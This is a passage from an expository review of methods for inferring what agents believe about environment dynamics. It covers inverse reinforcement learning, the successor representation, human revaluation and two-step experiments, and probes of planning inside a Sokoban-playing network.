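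In their experiment, however, Herman and colleagues set the believed kernel equal to the real one. Most of the identification comes from this assumption, because it makes every observed transition evidence about the demonstrator's beliefs. The model also has few parameters. The reward has two weights, one for how light a square is on a satellite image and one for the goal. All forest squares share the same movement probabilities, as do all open squares.

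The simulated demonstrator moved in the intended direction with probability 0.8 on open ground but only 0.3 in forest, so it had to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer, safer routes. Avoiding a shortcut was evidence that forest was hard to cross, even if the record contained few attempts. Herman and colleagues used this evidence to estimate the transitions more accurately than methods that only counted outcomes, especially with few demonstrations. Their estimates also predicted behaviour better on a second map. But the demonstrator had correct beliefs, so the experiment didn't test whether the method can find false beliefs.

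Benac and colleagues make the related assumption that the expert is near-optimal in the real environment. If a clinician avoids a drug because of a mistaken belief about its effects, the method could reproduce that mistake in its estimate of those effects.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the believed and real kernels to differ, but penalise believed kernels that make the observed transitions improbable. The researcher sets the size of the penalty according to how accurate the expert's beliefs are likely to be. Without the penalty, a high reward or an over-optimistic belief about where the action leads could explain a choice equally well. Wei and colleagues say the penalty eases this ambiguity only "to some extent".

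With a large penalty, the believed kernel must match reality wherever the expert went. Elsewhere, the fitting process pushes it towards outcomes that are bad for the learner's policy, which makes the learner cautious in unfamiliar situations. In simulated robot tasks, Wei and colleagues obtained better policies this way than earlier methods that learn from a fixed dataset. But a kernel chosen for its bad outcomes is a poor guide to what the expert expects in those situations, and the quality of the policies doesn't show whether the inferred beliefs are right.

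Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a learner tries to infer both a person's reward and the rule that turns it into behaviour from a single stream of data. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that even if the learner favours the simplest combination of the two, there will always be degenerate solutions that fit the data without capturing what the person wants.

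Inference becomes easier if the observer can list the possible transition kernels in advance. *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a grid with one blocked square, where the observer knows only a list of candidate squares and tries to identify the blocked one from the agent's policy. A detour around one candidate would be informative, but if none of the candidates lies near a useful route, the policy may be the same whichever one is blocked.

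Ghatrani and Ghate (2023), in *Inverse Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities*, ask whether any suitable kernel exists. In one version, the rewards are known and the aim is to find a policy and a kernel that produce given target values. Such a pair exists if each state's target lies between its lowest reward plus γ times the lowest target and its highest reward plus γ times the highest target. In the three-state environment, with targets of 4 for A and 0 for C, B's target could be anything from 1 to 3.5.

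The other version, finding a kernel that makes a given policy optimal, is the bilinear problem described earlier. Ghatrani and Ghate compared an exact method with two approximate ones on randomly generated MDPs. Sequential linear programming, which repeatedly replaces the problem with a linear approximation, was the fastest and found the best solutions. They also tested it on inventory control, equipment replacement and choosing among uncertain options. These tests measure how well the method solves the optimisation problem. The resulting kernel need not be the one that a particular person believes in, so using it to infer beliefs would require a further assumption.

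### Beliefs about a lunar lander

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) identify false beliefs by giving people tasks with known rewards. They assume that a person randomises according to the formula above and has the same beliefs in every task. Their method fits a separate set of Q-values to the choices in each task, and requires every set to satisfy the Bellman equation under a single believed kernel, which is also fitted.

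One task is usually not enough to infer a person's beliefs about the dynamics. If the person is trying to reach a single target, the method can explain any action by supposing that they expected it to lead straight there. With several targets, the method has to explain movements in different directions using the same believed kernel.

The form of the reward also affects what an observer can infer. Batra's alternative kernels preserve every advantage for every reward r(s,a). The same algebra applies to a person who randomises between actions, so those kernels also produce the same choice probabilities, however many tasks with rewards of this form the observer uses. Reddy and colleagues instead use rewards that can depend on the next state. A person who expects a button to lead to the target then also expects the bonus for reaching it, which links the believed transition directly to a known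 reward.

To narrow down the person's possible beliefs further, researchers sometimes assume that the person is wrong only about which action does what. The person may think "left" does what "down" really does, but not that it does something no available action does.

They first tested the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they knew. In a 7 × 7 grid, the users had mixed up the four direction buttons. The inferred beliefs were more accurate with more targets. The users' beliefs were easier to recover when the mix-up was the same everywhere than when it varied across the grid. The extra assumption about actions helped in the first case but had mixed effects in the second.

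Another simulated user steered a moving point but ignored inertia, believing that the arrow keys set the point's velocity when they actually accelerated it. The method correctly recovered this belief from 49 tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each.

Reddy and colleagues also used the inferred beliefs to learn the users' rewards in new grid tasks. This worked much better than assuming the users' beliefs were correct, and much better than a version of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated beliefs and rewards together. These results support learning beliefs first, from tasks with known rewards. But all the simulated users followed the choice rule that the method assumes, so the tests don't show whether real people follow it.

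Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine landing sites was a separate task. Reddy and colleagues searched 100 random settings of the game's physics for the one that would make the participants' play closest to optimal. They found that the players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

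They then used this result to assist the players. When a player pressed a button, the program worked out where the craft would go next under the physics the player believed in, and chose the action that came closest to producing that movement under the real physics. With this assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

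The results clearly show that the assistance worked, but they are weaker evidence that the players held the inferred belief. Someone who knows the physics perfectly but reacts slowly would also play as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because it takes less effort. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which could help players whatever their beliefs.

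The experiment also did not show that the method can tell one person's beliefs from another's. To assist each participant, the researchers used a model fitted to earlier participants' play, and later checked that the participant's own unassisted play led to the same model. Asking players to predict where the craft would be a second after each button press would have tested their beliefs more directly, because slow reactions would not affect the answers.

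## Experiments that change the rewards or the transitions

Agents that make the same choices in a fixed environment may choose differently when the environment changes. Suppose three agents have learned to choose x in B in the three-state environment. One stores only a table of Q-values, one plans with model 1 and one plans with model 2. The reward in A then drops from 2 to −2, and all three discover this by visiting A, without going back to B.

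The Q-learner lowers its entries for A from 4 towards −4, but its entries for B are still 2 for x and 1.5 for y, so it chooses x when it next reaches B. The planner with model 1 also chooses x, because x never leads to A in its model. Only the planner with model 2 switches to y.

Someone who sees an agent stay with x therefore can't tell whether it worked out that A's reward was irrelevant or couldn't take it into account. Changing C's reward distinguishes the two cases. If A's reward stays at 2 and C's rises from 0 to 2, C becomes worth 4 and y is worth 1.5 + ½ × 4 = 3.5. That is more than x is worth under model 1 (2.75) or model 2 (3), so both planners switch to y, while the Q-learner again stays with x.

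| Agent | Choice in B after A's reward falls to −2 | Choice in B after C's reward rises to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-table | x | x |
| Planner with model 1 | x | y |
| Planner with model 2 | y | y |

The two changes together distinguish all three agents, but an agent could pass both tests without planning with transition probabilities.

### The successor representation

Peter Dayan proposed in 1993 that an agent could store how often it expects to visit each state in future. This is the successor representation. As *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines it, the entry for states s and s' under a policy π is

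M(s,s') = E[ Σ γ^t · 1(s_t = s') ],

where the agent starts in s and follows π, and the indicator 1(s_t = s') equals 1 if the agent is in s' at time t and 0 otherwise. The entry is the expected number of visits to s', with later visits discounted. If rewards depend only on the state, the value of s is the sum of M(s,s') r(s') over all states s'.

The agent can learn M without storing one-step transition probabilities, using updates much like a Q-learner's. After moving from s to s', it shifts its row for s towards one visit to s plus γ times its row for s'.

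Suppose model 2 is true and the agent keeps a separate list of expected visits for each action in B. After x, it expects half a discounted visit to A and half to C, so x is worth 1 + ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 2. After y, it expects one discounted visit to C, so y is worth 1.5. When A's reward falls to −2, the agent puts the new reward into the same sum, gets 1 + ½ × (−2) = 0 for x, and switches to y. When C's reward rises to 2 instead, x is worth 3 and y is worth 3.5, so it also switches to y. In both tests, it makes the same choice as the planner with model 2.

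The agent with the successor representation has more trouble adapting to changed transitions. Suppose that model 1 is true, the rewards are the original ones, and both actions in C now lead to A. The agents discover this in C, without returning to B. C is now worth ½ × 4 = 2, which makes y worth 2.5 and x worth 2.25, so a planner with model 1 switches to y. The agent with the successor representation corrects its row for C, but its list for y in B is still based on staying in C forever. It therefore values y at 1.5 and x at 2, and chooses x. To correct the list, it has to choose y in B again and see what follows.

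The stored visits are also correct only if the agent keeps following its old policy. Under model 1, when C's reward rises to 2, the agent values x at 2, although choosing x once and y afterwards is worth 2.75. This error doesn't affect the agent's choice in B, but a similar error could affect its choice in other environments.

None of this means that M lacks information about the transitions. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under π, then

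M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹,

so P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. Letcher and colleagues note that earlier work had already established that such a representation is invertible. An observer with exact entries could therefore calculate every one-step probability under the policy, even though the agent can't carry a change in one step through to the states that lead up to it.

### Revaluation in people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, used this difference to test how people make choices. In their first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 short games. In each game, they first watched two sequences of three images and learned which sequence ended in the larger reward. They then saw the sequences only from the second image onwards. In some games, the researchers had swapped the final rewards. In others, they had swapped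 the links between the second and third images, so that each second image now led to the other sequence's ending. Participants then rated which of the two first images they preferred.

Either swap reverses which first image is better, but participants never saw the first images during the second phase. An agent with only stored values would therefore keep its old preference in both cases. A planner would reverse its preference in both, and an agent using the successor representation would reverse it only when the rewards had changed.

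The participants matched none of these predictions exactly. Their preferences shifted more after reward swaps than after link swaps (p < 0.01), but they shifted much more after link swaps than in control games where nothing changed (p < 0.001). In standardised terms, the difference between reward swaps and link swaps was about a third as large as the difference between link swaps and no change. Participants also took longer to answer after link swaps. Momennejad and colleagues could fit the ratings with a mixture of planning and the successor representation, but not with either alone.

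Another possible explanation is that people always plan but learn about rewards more easily than about links. The second experiment addressed this with an online game in which participants moved through the rooms of a castle. They started in the first room, chose one of two middle rooms, and from there chose one of the final rooms, which held the rewards. Of 115 recruits, 88 remained after the researchers excluded those who had not learned the best route.

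The new condition, "policy revaluation", added a large reward to a final room that participants could already reach from one of the middle rooms but previously had no reason to choose. They only had to learn about a reward, as in the ordinary reward condition. But someone relying on the successor representation would still expect to make the old choice in the middle room, and so would overlook the new reward when choosing in the first room.

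Participants switched their first choice less often after policy revaluation than after an ordinary reward change (p = 0.004), and about as often as after a change in the transitions (p = 0.58). The odds of switching were roughly twice as high after an ordinary reward change as in either of the other two conditions. This is good evidence against the idea that people simply learn transitions more slowly, because policy revaluation required learning no new transitions.

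The evidence that people also plan is less direct. Momennejad and colleagues point out that someone could replay remembered transitions while resting and use them to update the successor representation before making a choice. That person would adapt somewhat to changed transitions without planning at the moment of choice, but would still need a memory of individual transitions.

These experiments also don't identify an unknown kernel. The researchers taught participants a few deterministic links and then tested how they used them. If participants had held different beliefs about the links, it would have been hard to tell whether a failure to switch came from a mistaken belief or from a strategy that ignored the links.

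### The two-step task

Daw and colleagues introduced a test in 2011 that doesn't need a separate phase for changing the rewards, because they change throughout. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* describes the design. A participant first chooses between two options, here called left and right. Left leads to a red state 70% of the time and to a blue state otherwise, while right has the opposite probabilities. In each state, the participant chooses again between options that each pay money with a probability that drifts slowly between 0.25 and 0.75.

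The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a participant chooses left, unexpectedly reaches the blue state and wins money. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again because a reward followed that choice. A planner instead assigns a higher value to the blue state and switches to right, which usually leads there. Daw and colleagues found signs of both patterns in people's choices.

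Planning brings little extra money in this task. The first choice changes the probability of reaching a given state by only 40 percentage points. If the best option pays with probability 0.6 in the red state and 0.5 in the blue one, choosing the better first option raises the chance of winning by 4 percentage points. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* confirmed that planners did no better than model-free learners. A participant who doesn't plan may therefore be able to, but not find it worth the effort. Making the transitions more predictable would increase the benefit of planning, but it would also leave fewer trials with rare transitions, which are the trials that distinguish planning from model-free learning.

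The opposite result, when a participant does appear to plan, poses a more serious difficulty. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that model-free strategies can "masquerade as being model-based". One way is to use a richer description of the state. The simple learner treats every first choice as the same situation, but another learner could distinguish trials that follow a reward in the red state from trials that follow a reward in the blue state, and keep separate Q-values for each.

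Because the payment probabilities drift slowly, a state that has just paid is likely to pay again. After a reward in the blue state, choosing right will therefore be rewarded more often than choosing left. Ordinary Q-learning will learn this as a habit of choosing right after a reward in blue and left after a reward in red. On the trial with the rare transition, the learner switches to right, just as the planner does, but without ever predicting which state an action will lead to.

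*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task designed to prevent this. The transition probabilities occasionally reverse, so that left usually leads to the blue state. A planner that notices the reversal chooses left after winning in blue. The habit of choosing right after winning in blue works only while right usually leads to blue, so it has no advantage in the long run.

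An even richer description could include where each option has recently led. A learner with separate Q-values for each combination would again imitate the planner. But it would then have to track how the actions affect the next state, which is much of what a transition model does.

The same problem arises in the three-state environment. An agent that had trained with both rewards in A, and could tell which one applied, could keep a Q-table for each. It would then switch to y at the right moment without planning. A revaluation test is informative only if the agent hasn't already learned what to do after that change.

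### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Akam and colleagues' result is a reason to look inside the agent as well as at its choices. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this with a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. The network has no explicit model of the game. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and it updates these numbers three times before each move.

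Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition omits the usual requirement of an explicit world model.

To look for plans, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted whether the agent would enter a given square later in the level, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off that square, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

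That comparison matters because a probe could in principle compute the answer itself. Richens and colleagues note that with such methods it can be unclear whether a model is in the agent, the probe or both. Bush and colleagues' probes had only 160 parameters, so they probably weren't solving Sokoban.

When the researchers combined the predictions for all squares, they often saw connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network extended a route forwards from a box or backwards from a target, or replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behavior more closely. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from selected examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the network forms them.

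Bush and colleagues then altered the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They changed the network's activity so that the probe would read "never" on squares along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they made changes of similar size using random probes. The table gives the range across the network's three layers.

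| Route altered | Agent solved the level by the long route | With random probes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's path | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The plans therefore help cause the agent's behaviour. The random changes also worked fairly often, so some successes probably came from disrupting the short route rather than installing a new plan, but this can't account for most of the effect.

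The experiment doesn't establish which transition kernel the agent has learned. The probes decode what the agent is going to do and which boxes it is going to push. Like the successor representation, these predictions depend on the agent's policy, and they don't cover the effects of actions the agent doesn't plan to take. Two sets of rules that differ only in those effects could be consistent with the same plans.

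The interventions have a similar limitation. Writing "never" on a square makes the agent avoid it, but this could reflect an intention not to go there rather than a belief that it can't. To get evidence about a kernel, researchers would have to decode the predicted result of every action, including the ones the agent rejects. They could then alter one prediction and check whether the agent's choices change as the altered rule implies. Letcher and colleagues accept Bush and colleagues' work as evidence of implicit forward models, but note that it doesn't address whether such a model is unique.

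Bush and colleagues also give examples in which the agent changes its plan after walls appear or disappear. The agent can see the walls. If the state includes their positions, adding or removing a wall changes the state but not the transition rules. Changing the rules, for example by letting the player pull boxes, would be a harder test of whether the agent adapts to new transitions.

### What it could mean to know the dynamics

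These experiments use different standards for whether an agent knows the dynamics. An agent meets the recoverability standard if an observer could work out the dynamics from its values or policy. The causal standard requires the agent to have an internal representation of the dynamics that helps produce its choices. The dispositional standard requires the agent to be able to adapt correctly when the environment changes.

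An agent can meet one standard and fail another. In the ring of four cells with the puddle, an observer who knows the rewards can recover every transition from the Q-table, but the Q-learner has no representation of the transitions that it could use to plan. An agent with the successor representation does better, since an observer can recover the transitions under its policy and the stored visits cause its choices, but it adapts only to some changes. A planner that relies on model 2 when model 1 is true has a representation that causes its choices, but that representation is wrong, so the planner switches to y when it should stay with x.

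One objection to the recoverability account is that the observer supplies too much. The observer must give P-learning the reward function, because without it any transition kernel would fit the Q-values. The observer also performs the inversion, which the agent may be unable to do. Similarly, a scientist can infer past rainfall from tree rings, but we don't conclude that the tree knows about rainfall.

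Defenders can reply that the information about the dynamics comes from the agent's values, not from what the observer contributes. The same reward function is compatible with any dynamics, so it can't by itself explain why an extracted kernel is accurate. In Letcher and colleagues' experiments, agents that performed better yielded more accurate kernels, although the observer used the same method each time.

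The reply is stronger for Richens and colleagues' method, which needs no reward function. The same procedure works for every agent and environment that meets the theorem's assumptions, so it can't have the dynamics of a particular environment built in. Richens and colleagues contrast their method with Savage's approach, which could assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random. Their method recovers the true dynamics to within a stated error, which would be impossible if the agent's policy contained no information about them.

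This answers the objection that the observer supplied the information, but it doesn't show that the agent can use it. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but someone who knows the rules doesn't necessarily know the best moves. Equivalent information can also take very different forms. Letcher and colleagues cite a result that, in some environments, a circuit that computes the kernel can be exponentially smaller than one that computes Q*.

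In Reacher, planning inside the extracted model worked for goals the agent had not been trained on, which Letcher and colleagues take as a sign of "hidden generalisation capabilities" in the agent. But the agent could not produce this new behaviour without an extractor and a separate planner. Recoverability is therefore best understood as a claim about the information the agent acquired in training.

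The causal account avoids this objection because it requires the agent itself to use the information. However, it is hard to decide what counts as a representation of the dynamics. Plans and expected state visits both depend on the dynamics and cause choices, but neither is a list of transition probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also warn that it can be circular to test an agent by altering a representation and checking whether the agent responds sensibly. Researchers who assume that an agent will act well after such an intervention have already assumed that it has a causal model of its world. Bush and colleagues largely avoid this problem by measuring how often the agent responds as predicted.

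On the dispositional account, how much an agent knows about the dynamics depends on which changes it can handle. Failure is hard to interpret, because an agent may have a good model but plan badly with it. Success can also mislead, because learned habits can look like model-based planning, as they can in the two-step task.

An agent that knows the transition kernel perfectly can still fail after some changes to the environment. According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. They consider a state with two variables that change in the same step, where one causes the other. The kernel gives the probability of each combination of values, which is enough to plan for any goal, but it almost never shows which variable causes the other.

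Suppose the warehouse has a conveyor belt and a warning light, and whenever the belt stops, the light comes on in the same step. The robot knows exactly how likely this is after each of its actions. The belt's stopping may trigger the light, or the light's circuit may stop the belt. If an electrician disconnects the light, the belt will still stop in the first case but may keep running in the second. The original transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so the robot can't use them to tell what the belt will do now.
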